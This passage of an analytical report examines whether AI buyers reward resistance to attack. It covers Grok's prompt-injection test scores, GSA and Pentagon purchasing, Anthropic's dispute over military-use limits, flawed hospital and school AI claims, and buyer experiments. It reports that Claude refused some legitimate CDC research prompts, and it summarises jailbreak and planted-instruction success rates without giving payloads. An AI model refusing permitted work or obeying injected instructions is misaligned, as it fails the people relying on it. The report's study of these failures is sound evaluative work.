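Few contracts make a vendor pay when an attack succeeds, so buyers usually have their best chance to act on safety evidence before they sign. Outsiders can see both the evidence and the decision for a handful of purchases. The US government kept xAI's Grok in its catalogue after some of its own staff warned about the model. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude after Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use. Hospitals and schools bought systems on accuracy claims that researchers or regulators later challenged.

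### Grok 4 and its missing system card

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no testing. Hendrycks said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. A buyer who followed Grossman's reasoning would have assumed the worst. Buyers also had a more direct warning, because an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X that month.

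The Pentagon nonetheless gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July, along with similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On the day of the announcement, the security company SplxAI published the results of more than 1,000 attack scenarios. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* gives the scores.

| System | Security score | Safety score |
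|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without added instructions | 33% | 18% |
| Grok 4 without added instructions | 0.3% | 0.42% |
| Grok 4 with light security instructions | 90% | 98% |

Without added instructions, Grok obeyed the attacker in more than 99 percent of prompt-injection tests. It was also tested with light instructions, roughly what an ordinary software company might write, and with a stricter set, which improved the scores only slightly.

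A seller could truthfully quote either pair of Grok scores. It could also mislead a buyer by comparing Grok's 90 percent with GPT-4o's 33 percent, since only Grok had the extra instructions. If the security score is the share of attacks that failed, one attack in ten still worked on Grok with those instructions. SplxAI sells tests of AI systems and benefits when buyers worry about attacks, but it also published the results that favoured Grok.

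For a federal agency, it mattered a lot who would write the instructions. An integrator may write them for a finished product, but an agency that buys direct access to a model may have to write them on its own, and GAO found that agencies had few experts.

### GSA's tests and the September agreement

In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, describes how the agency tested models with no added instructions, with ordinary ones and with "negative" ones, presumably written to provoke bad behaviour. GSA was studying both whether models produced hate speech and how well they withstood attacks. A safety board would then decide whether a family of models met its standards. Few buyers test this carefully, but approving a whole family assumes that its members behave alike.

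By August, GSA had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but not with xAI. FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* cites a Wired report in which two unnamed people said they believed the deal had collapsed because of Grok's hateful posts. GSA replied that the absence of a model didn't mean it had made a final decision.

On 25 September, GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for 42 cents per agency until March 2027. It praised the models' reasoning and promised secure access, but gave no test results. The public account of the tests comes from an unnamed GSA official in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. The official said the safety team had tried to reproduce the reported failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4 and find their cause, and had also tested for bias. The chief data officer's office then decided that agencies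 could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines.

An agency that relied on these public statements knew that GSA had tested Grok, but not how often attacks had succeeded or what the guidelines required. The official's account also didn't mention Grok 4 Fast, though GSA may have tested it too. Results for Grok 4 wouldn't necessarily apply to Grok 4 Fast, which was designed to be cheaper to run.

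### Warnings from inside the government

In early 2026, users got Grok to generate sexualised images of women and children. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand, and several countries opened inquiries. *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, by Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that federal rules required agencies to suspend Grok pending a full review. It quotes Musk's explanation that "adversarial hacking" of prompts could produce unexpected results. If Musk was right, the images were evidence of weak adversarial robustness.

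At the end of February, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that government staff had also raised concerns. Much of the article relies on unnamed sources, who may have had their own reasons for talking.

| What the newspaper reported | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" | Quotation from an internal report |
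| A GSA team sent that report to senior officials | Unnamed people |
| A classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that other models didn't share | Unnamed people |
| Under President Biden, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue Grok, partly because xAI had done too little red-teaming | Unnamed people |
| In recent government tests, manipulated data corrupted Grok more easily than other models | Unnamed people who had reviewed Grok |
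| GSA "followed established procedures" and kept Grok in its catalogue | Josh Gruenbaum, head of GSA's acquisition service |

Gruenbaum also said that GSA rigorously evaluates leading models, including xAI's. In his statement, he defended the process but did not dispute the finding, and officials who follow a process correctly can still buy a fragile system.

The internal finding may be compatible with GSA's decision in September. The warning in the report was about "unguarded configurations", and SplxAI's results suggest that even simple instructions could make Grok much safer. GSA could reasonably offer a model that needs extra protection if it told agencies which protections to add. In its announcement, GSA promised agencies help from xAI's engineers but didn't list any required safeguards.

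The evidence may have changed one decision. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Grok stayed off USAi, the government's platform for trying models, largely because of safety concerns. GSA may have been stricter there because it runs USAi itself, while agencies that buy from the catalogue are responsible for their own systems.

### Grok in military systems

Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (23 February 2026) reported that xAI had signed an agreement for classified use, which an unnamed defence official confirmed. Until then, Claude had been the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's demand to be allowed to use Grok for all lawful purposes.

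The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the tests behind this decision. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, called xAI a "national champion" and said he looked forward to using Grok more widely. The Wall Street Journal reported that Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, had resigned two weeks earlier. Unnamed people told the newspaper he left partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. When the newspaper asked Johnson, he pointed to a post praising his team.

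Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon how it planned to reduce the risks of using Grok in classified systems. Her letter cites the newspaper and Axios among its sources, so it doesn't independently confirm what they reported.

A classified network keeps outsiders from using Grok, which makes many jailbreaks harder. But intelligence staff may ask a model to read documents written by an adversary, who could hide instructions in them, so prompt injection could matter more there than in a permit office. A compliant model may still be useful for some work. Unnamed people told the newspaper that officials had found Grok good at imitating an enemy in war games.

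The Pentagon went further in August by adding Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday AI use, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about three million military and civilian workers could use them. The Pentagon cleared both models at Impact Level 5, its highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns the environment that stores and processes the data, so it is little evidence of whether Grok would follow instructions hidden in a document.

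FAR.AI's cheap universal jailbreak of the newer Grok 4.5 suggests robustness was still a problem for xAI, though the Pentagon's version may have different safeguards. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report that GSA or the Pentagon had withdrawn Grok, or that anyone had successfully attacked a government deployment of it. Victims might not notice such an attack, and the Pentagon might not disclose it.

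### Anthropic's limits on military use

The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in the same week that xAI's classified agreement became public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the dispute, based mostly on facts neither side contested.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

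Anthropic based its refusal partly on its product's weaknesses. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic thought that a model used for surveillance might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also said that dropping the limits would betray its founding purpose.

Sellers rarely tell a major customer what their product can't safely do, but Anthropic did, as did the drone vendor that Johnson and colleagues describe. The Pentagon objected because Anthropic wanted to write its limits into the contract.

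The Pentagon argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. His under secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in an operation abroad. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account of the later appeal by the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

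A buyer has good reason to worry about a model that refuses legitimate work, because refusals that stop someone planning a poisoning can also obstruct a public-health scientist. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which studies dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to fix the problem.

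The evidence that Anthropic could sabotage a running system was much weaker. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Its two bans were contract terms that it had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and relied instead on its lack of trust in Anthropic.

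Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
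| Legal definition of the risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Position at the latest report | Government's appeal pending in October | Anthropic's request for a rehearing undecided on 20 November |

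The appeals court accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It gave little weight to the fact that Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model, because the Pentagon would keep needing new versions and Anthropic would train them. That is a fair concern about any long AI contract, including one with a developer that accepted the Pentagon's terms. Testing each version would reduce the risk, though testers can only sample a model's behaviour.

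Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

Neither case is over. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) lists the California appeal as ongoing in October. Morse expects the full Washington court to rehear the other case, because it has reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic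 a supply chain risk*, 2026). The same appeals court refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It judged that the possible financial harm to one company mattered less than interfering with military procurement during a conflict.

Anthropic clearly lost a customer over its safety limits, but the dispute is weak evidence about demand for robustness, since the Pentagon didn't claim that outsiders could attack Claude more easily than rival models. The dispute could still make vendors less candid, because a company that saw what happened to Anthropic may keep its doubts about a product to itself. By the appeals court's reasoning, that would be an overreaction, because a vendor could disclose the same weaknesses and leave the decision to the military. The Pentagon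 would then still have the information it needs to use the model carefully, though the vendor would have to trust it to do so.

The government also remained interested in Anthropic's technology. According to news reports in the California court record, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model by about April.

### Error rates that hospitals couldn't check

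Hospitals have had more time than most buyers to compare a vendor's accuracy figures with results in practice. Epic, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, offered a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before researchers published a thorough independent test.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on about 38,500 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The researchers measured how often the model gave a patient who developed sepsis a higher risk score than one who didn't; random guessing would score 50 percent. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but the researchers found 63 percent. At the alert level they tested, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552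 patients with sepsis, and only about 12 percent of the patients it flagged had the condition.

Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, as it advised customers to do. A different alert level would have changed the balance between missed patients and false alarms, but it couldn't have improved the 63 percent, which covers every possible alert level. In 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now recommended training it on each hospital's own data. An outside test therefore seems to have improved the product, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it.

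Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals generative AI that summarised patients' charts, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company after investigators concluded that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

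Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures. It paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated any such rate it advertised. The investigation didn't establish that the software had harmed a patient.

Hospitals would have struggled to check the claim. If the rate was per summary, a hospital would have had to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. But it could have asked how many summaries Pieces had reviewed and who decided which errors were severe. If Pieces had reviewed 5,000 summaries and found no severe errors, the hospital could have been 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 60 in 100,000.

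### Weapon scanners in schools

Schools that bought scanners from Evolv Technologies had a problem closer to adversarial robustness, because a student carrying a knife is trying to get past the system. Evolv said its scanners used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects such as phones and keys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said more than 800 American schools used them, and in November 2024 it accused the company of making unsupported claims.

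The FTC's complaint describes a school where an Evolv scanner failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which a student then used to stab another student in October 2022. Staff raised the scanner's sensitivity, after which half of its alarms were false. Evolv could therefore have demonstrated good detection at one setting and few false alarms at another, even if no single setting achieved both. A buyer needs the rates of missed weapons and false alarms measured at the same setting.

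An outside laboratory had already tested the scanners. In 2022, the BBC obtained an unpublished report in which testers at a University of Southern Mississippi research centre found that the scanner missed large knives in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs. With so few walk-throughs, the true miss rate could have been from about 22 to 63 percent, but even the lower figure would have mattered to a school. The public version of the report gave the system an average score of 2.84 out of 3 and left out the knife result.

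Evolv settled with the FTC without admitting wrongdoing, and said the case concerned its past marketing and not how well the scanners worked. It agreed to stop making unsupported claims and to let certain schools cancel their contracts, an option schools don't usually get when a vendor's claim proves doubtful.

New York City police tested Evolv's scanners in the subway for 30 days in 2024, and had not signed a contract with the company when they released the results. They scanned passengers 2,749 times, found 12 knives and no guns, and had 118 false alarms. The trial gave the city a good estimate of how often it would stop innocent passengers, but not of how many weapons the scanners missed, because officers didn't search everyone the scanners let through. To measure missed weapons, the city would have had to send testers through with hidden ones.

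### A company buyer with a certified vendor

Company purchases seldom leave as much evidence, but a security failure in 2025 revealed some details of one. McDonald's restaurants used a recruitment chatbot from Paradox.ai to screen job applicants. Two security researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, logged into an old test account with "123456" as both the username and the password. They then found a second flaw that could have let them open up to 64 million applicant records, though they opened only a few. Paradox.ai fixed the problem within a day, and McDonald's publicly blamed its supplier.

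The journalist Brian Krebs pointed out that Paradox.ai had announced passing SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 audits in 2019. These audits cover the security of the vendor's organisation, where certificates should be most informative. The test account had existed since at least 2019, and later penetration tests had missed it. McDonald's hasn't said how much weight it gave to the audits, so it isn't clear that they misled the company. The researchers also didn't need to manipulate the chatbot's model, so even a very low attack success rate wouldn't have protected the applicants.

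There seems to be no equally detailed public case of a bank or other company rejecting an AI product because it failed an attack test. In the clearest examples of an evaluation stopping a purchase, the buyer was a government agency and the evaluation concerned something other than resistance to attack. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, dropped a suicide-prevention system.

### What reported cases leave out

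A collection of known cases will make procurement look worse than it is, because failures attract reporters, regulators and lawsuits, while good decisions can go unreported. If a bank tests a chatbot, breaks it and chooses another, for example, a confidentiality agreement may stop it from telling anyone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 AI purchases go badly, and the public hears about 20 of those and 5 of the 950 that go well. Failures would then make up 80% of reported purchases but only 5% of all purchases.

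For deliberate attacks, the bias can also be in the opposite direction. A chatbot that sends one file to a stranger may leave no sign that anyone will notice, whereas a stabbing is obvious.

The two largest cases are also politically unusual. Musk had been an adviser to President Trump, and Anthropic had publicly criticised the administration's views on military AI. Few cities or companies choose chatbots under that kind of political pressure. Even complete records would not show how the Pentagon would have treated a vendor with Grok's test results and Anthropic's contract terms, or the reverse.

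Researchers could avoid much of this bias by choosing purchases before anyone knows how they will turn out. They might pick 100 AI solicitations at random, record what safety evidence each vendor supplied and who won, and return at renewal to test the systems in use. Public agencies publish enough solicitations to begin, but the researchers would need the agencies' permission to attack the systems.

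## Whether buyers' demands have changed what vendors build

Some AI models became much harder to attack during 2026, and their developers advertise this. Buyers' demands may be part of the reason, but nobody appears to have separated their effect from the effects of regulation, public incidents and developers' concern for their reputations. Following 100 purchases until renewal would show whether robust systems win contracts, but not whether vendors made them robust in order to win. Several large buyers have also made decisions that gave vendors little reason to spend more on robustness.

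### What professional buyers choose in experiments

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical products that differ in several ways, and researchers estimate how much each difference affected their choices. Researchers do not seem to have published one in which professional purchasers chose between AI systems that differ in resistance to attack. In the closest experiments, professionals were asked about other purchases.

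Wissel (2024), in *Firm Compliance and Governance of Open Source Software Activities*, recruited 105 people who help select software suppliers. Each made 16 choices between two suppliers and could reject both. Some suppliers were certified as complying with the licences of the open-source software in their products, either by an outside auditor or by themselves through a free online questionnaire.

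| What the supplier has | Compared with | Effect on the odds of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive relevant experience | No experience | 13.5 times |
| Regular past work with the buyer | No past work | 4.1 times |
| Third-party certificate | No certificate | 3.6 times |
| Self-issued certificate | No certificate | 2.5 times |
| Numerous recommendations | No recommendations | 2.4 times |
| Above-average total cost | Below-average cost | 0.45 times |

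Either kind of certificate was enough to offset an above-average cost, which is encouraging for vendors who pay for outside audits. But a vendor's experience mattered far more, so a new company with a robust chatbot could still lose to an established company with a fragile one.

Buyers' trust in self-certification is less encouraging. A self-issued certificate multiplied a supplier's odds by about 1.8 among buyers who hadn't heard of the standard behind it, and by about 3.3 among those who had. Wissel suggests that informed buyers know how much work a thorough self-certification takes. But a careless supplier can get the same badge, and buyers can't tell the difference. *Certification of Open Source Software Compliance* (2026), the journal version of the experiment, concludes that self-certification can be a viable substitute for an outside audit. That may be true for a supplier trying to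 win contracts, but the experiment didn't test whether self-certified suppliers comply as well as audited ones.

Wissel argues that a cheap certificate can still be credible because a supplier caught lying would lose future business, but buyers are less likely to catch a false claim about robustness.

Buyers who saw open-source software as riskier gave more weight to third-party certificates. Each extra point on a five-point scale of perceived risk multiplied the advantage of having a certificate by about 1.5. Outside tests of AI might therefore become more valuable to vendors if buyers see AI as riskier as they learn more about prompt injection.

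The experiment probably overstates how much ordinary buyers care. Wissel found some participants through mailing lists for people interested in open-source software, including one run by the project behind the standard, and 53 percent of the sample already knew the standard. About two-thirds worked in Germany. The offers also described cost only as below average, average or above average, so the results can't be used to estimate what price buyers would pay.

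*Purchasing Managers' Willingness to Pay for Attributes that Constitute Sustainability* (Wissel, Goebel, Reuter and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which purchasing managers were willing to pay 2.59 percent more if an outside body checked a supplier's compliance with sustainability standards than if the supplier only signed a contract. On a $200,000 chatbot, the same premium would be $5,180. A vendor with many customers could fund serious attack testing from such a premium, but a small integrator with three customers probably couldn't.

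Public buyers may care more about avoiding bad suppliers than about finding excellent ones. Tukiainen, Blesse and colleagues (2024), in *What are the priorities of bureaucrats?*, had 933 procurement officials in Finland and Germany choose between pairs of tender outcomes. The outcomes differed in price, promised quality, number of bids, the winner's past performance, whether there was a lawsuit, and whether the winner was local. A winner with a bad record put officials off most, and an unexpectedly high price had about two-thirds as much effect. Officials reacted much more strongly to bad records and high prices than to good records and low prices.

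If officials buy AI in the same way, a vendor gains more from avoiding a public failure than from being the most robust on the market. It would have more reason to fix weaknesses that could cause a scandal than to prevent attacks that nobody notices or to publish an honest attack success rate that might look bad.

Officials told Tukiainen and colleagues that quality was their top priority, but trust in the supplier mattered most in the experiment. Surveys of buyers' priorities therefore call for some caution. Gartner's *Why Security Is a Priority for Software Buyers in 2024* found that 48 percent of business software buyers named security as a factor in choosing a product, almost as many as the 49 percent who named price. Those figures don't show whether the same people would pay 20 percent more for the more secure product.

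### What users say and what they pay for

Researchers have tested AI labels more directly on people who use AI than on people who buy it for organisations. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which some participants saw an AI system with a certification label and others saw one without. The label increased trust in the system and intention to use it, and a label that listed the principles behind it worked better than a simple one. In the third experiment, people who had seen a labelled system trusted an unlabelled one less.

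Grossman's argument depends on buyers reacting to silent vendors in this way. But the participants responded to the label and could not check the system behind it. A lenient certificate could have the same effect as a rigorous one, and would also make honest vendors without a certificate look worse. The first experiment used a convenience sample of 128 people, mostly from Germany, recruited through social media and direct messages.

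*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) found in interviews that labels could ease concerns about privacy and data protection, but that concerns about a model's performance were harder to address.

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, used real payments instead of hypothetical choices. The 610 online participants could let an AI assistant personalise a shopping task. Personalisation raised their earnings, but their data might leak to a pricing algorithm that would make them a worse offer. In a comparison group, a lottery imposed the same cost without a leak.

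When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half used the assistant, as many as in the comparison group. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, fewer used it than in the comparison group. Not knowing the risk seems to have put people off more than the risk itself. Participants also bid more than the researchers' model predicted for a label that would reveal for certain whether a new system handled data safely.

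Erlei and colleagues told every participant about the danger, whereas cities often buy AI without asking the vendor anything. The label in their experiment was also more informative than any real certificate. A vendor could therefore be wrong to conclude from the experiment that it would lose fewer customers by publishing a mediocre attack success rate than by saying nothing.

Outside experiments, people seldom pay for privacy protection. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. More than 80 percent were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 percent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. In a choice experiment, the same people valued a guarantee that no human would read their conversations at $11.20 a month, and a guarantee that the company wouldn't train models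 on them at $2.97. Price was still the most common main reason for a choice, at 38 percent.

Part of the gap probably comes from ignorance, since about 60 percent of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did took more steps to protect themselves. Organisations may behave differently because they have lawyers and security staff, but the gap is a good reason to look at what they buy as well as what they say.

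### Attack results as a selling point

Developers have started to compete on resistance to prompt injection, at least in their documents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it compared the model's attack success rate with the much higher rates of models from Meta and OpenAI. A company usually names its rivals in such a comparison only if it expects some readers to care. Businesses that want agents to read their email and browse the web are an obvious audience.

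Federal procurement rules probably didn't cause the improvement between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5. OMB no longer required red-teaming results by then, and GSA's contract clause took effect three months after Opus 5 came out. Private customers may have asked for better protection in confidential negotiations, as optimists would predict.

Other motives could plausibly explain this work. Developers also sell agents to consumers, and a widely shared video of a hijacked browser could damage that business. Security researchers publish successful attacks, which embarrasses the developers of the affected models. Anthropic describes safety as its founding purpose, so it might have done the same work with less demand from customers.

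The comparison also fits Milgrom's model of selective disclosure. A developer that leads on a test has reason to publish the results, whether or not buyers have rejected a product over them. A developer with poor results that began publishing them after losing a contract would be stronger evidence of demand, but there seems to be no public example of this.

### Evaluation for federal buyers

Purchasing itself has most clearly changed how the government tests models. GSA launched USAi in 2025 and lets agencies use it for free before they decide what to buy. In March 2026, GSA agreed to work on these evaluations with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

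Under the agreement, CAISI will give GSA software tools and advice for choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and will help with hands-on tests in real federal work. The two bodies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This addresses the shortage of experts that GAO found. It also spreads the cost of testing over many purchases, which makes testing worthwhile in the hidden-quality model.

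But GSA didn't mention attacks in its announcement, and CAISI's tests could concentrate on how well a model summarises a document. GSA also didn't say what would happen to a vendor whose model did badly. A developer whose model wasn't on USAi could lose federal business if agencies treated the platform as a shortlist. If they treated it as a free trial, a model that was vulnerable to attack might still do very well because agencies liked its writing style.

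The agreement is therefore good evidence that a large buyer wants better tests, but it is not yet evidence that those tests have changed what vendors build. Researchers could learn more if GSA published test results for each model version and recorded which weaknesses vendors fixed before the model reached the platform.

Vendors and agencies also need to trust the evaluator. By November 2026, the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. If vendors thought political favour could affect their results, they would have less reason to invest in robustness and more to invest in lobbying.

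### Promises to hire auditors

In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors to monitor the safety of their models. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, they must hire the auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date.

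Buyers could benefit from these audits. A city choosing between two chatbots, for example, would like to know that someone outside the developer had examined the underlying model. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The published commitments also don't require the companies to show customers the results. Because the companies will choose their own auditors, they have an incentive to look for a lenient one, the same incentive Anderson described in security evaluations.

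Purchasing probably played a small part at most. The dates came from a White House task force implementing an accord the companies had signed in September, and nothing in the commitments ties them to a contract. The government acted more like a regulator relying on persuasion than a customer. Its size as a customer may have made the companies more willing to agree, particularly after the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, but its power to pass laws and control exports may have done the same.

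### Deals for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA announced that federal agencies could use AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic for $1 each. It later added Grok for 42 cents per agency. At these prices, a developer that spends an extra $10 million on defences against prompt injection can't recover the money by charging agencies more for a robust product.

Low prices could in principle make safety matter more, because an agency that pays the same for every model can choose the one that resists attack best without spending more. Vendors with robust models would then gain users, even if they didn't earn more. But GSA accepted all these companies into its catalogue and left each agency to compare how well their models resist attack.

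The vendors presumably expect to be paid later. Federal employees who have used a chatbot for a year may not want to give it up, and their agencies may then renew at a normal price. *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* (Edwards, 2025) warns that the government could come to depend on a few companies, and that a single breach at one of them could expose sensitive data. Dependence would also make the threat of non-renewal less effective, since a vendor has less to fear from a failed test if the buyer can't easily leave.

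The discounts make it harder to use federal spending as a measure of demand, because the government would pay almost the same small sum for a robust model as for a fragile one. They don't prove that GSA ignored safety, since it tested Grok before adding it and a low price is attractive to any public buyer.

### Companies that chose Chinese open-weight models

Companies' adoption of Chinese open-weight models is some evidence against the optimistic view. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes a November report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The report used Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, as examples. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that cost, customisation and performance close to that of the best models were driving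 adoption, and did not list security among the reasons.

The companies use these models for substantial work. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. It estimated that replacing one of them, part of a larger system, could take six months.

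Buyers had public warnings about at least one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of the company's models. Agents that used DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents that used leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

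Airbnb and DoorDash may have considered these results. CAISI tested DeepSeek, while Airbnb runs Qwen, and each company may have added its own filters and limits. Newer Chinese models may also be more robust, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results in Maple and colleagues' jailbreak tests suggest. DoorDash must have had a process for approving its 25 families, though it isn't clear whether that included testing them with attacks. A weaker model can be a reasonable choice for summarising support calls if it can't send messages or open other files.

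Running the models on American servers, as Airbnb does, greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, but it does not stop a guest from hiding instructions in a message to the assistant. A company could therefore solve the security problem that politicians discuss most without addressing the one closest to adversarial robustness. The committees partly recognise this, since they warn that the models' security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They also have a political interest in presenting Chinese technology as dangerous, and they propose building up American alternatives.

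Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid the developers of the Chinese models they use. This removes the link between buyers' choices and developers' revenue on which the theory of market repair depends. A developer that gives its model away doesn't lose revenue when a careful company rejects it or gain any when a company adopts a more robust version. It may still care about its reputation, or hope to sell cloud services later. Companies selling closed models are the ones that lose revenue directly, partly because competing models are free.

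The House Homeland Security Committee compares the trend to American networks' use of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned in 2012 that the equipment was a threat, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to pay to remove it. The public warning did little to change purchases until money and legal force followed.

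### Whether vendors disclose more

Vendors' transparency scores have not risen steadily as AI purchasing has grown, which suggests that buyers do not reward disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores leading developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

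The fall in scores isn't as bad as it looks, because the index changed many of its questions and added several less open companies. It also covers subjects such as training data and computing power, which a city buying a permit chatbot may not care about. Still, a general demand for openness among buyers can't easily explain the differences between companies. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI scored 14 even though it won large federal agreements that year. IBM sells mainly to businesses, so its customers may have asked for more openness, but it could equally have decided to make openness part of its brand.

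The AI Agent Index is more relevant to buyers because it covers products that take actions. Its 2025 edition examined 30 widely used agents. The developers of 25 had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 of the 30 there was no public information about third-party testing. Some vendors may share results privately with large customers. But a lack of public information remains common, as pessimists would expect, and these agents were popular enough to be included despite it.

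### How to isolate the effect of purchasing

Researchers could separate purchasing from the other causes by comparing vendors that a new buying rule affects with similar vendors that it doesn't. Suppose a large group of cities announces that from next January it will award points for low attack success rates. Researchers would test integrators that sell mostly to those cities and integrators that sell mostly to shops and restaurants, once before the announcement and again a year after it, using attacks that neither group had seen.

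| | Before the rule | A year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrators that sell to the cities | 30% | 12% | −18 points |
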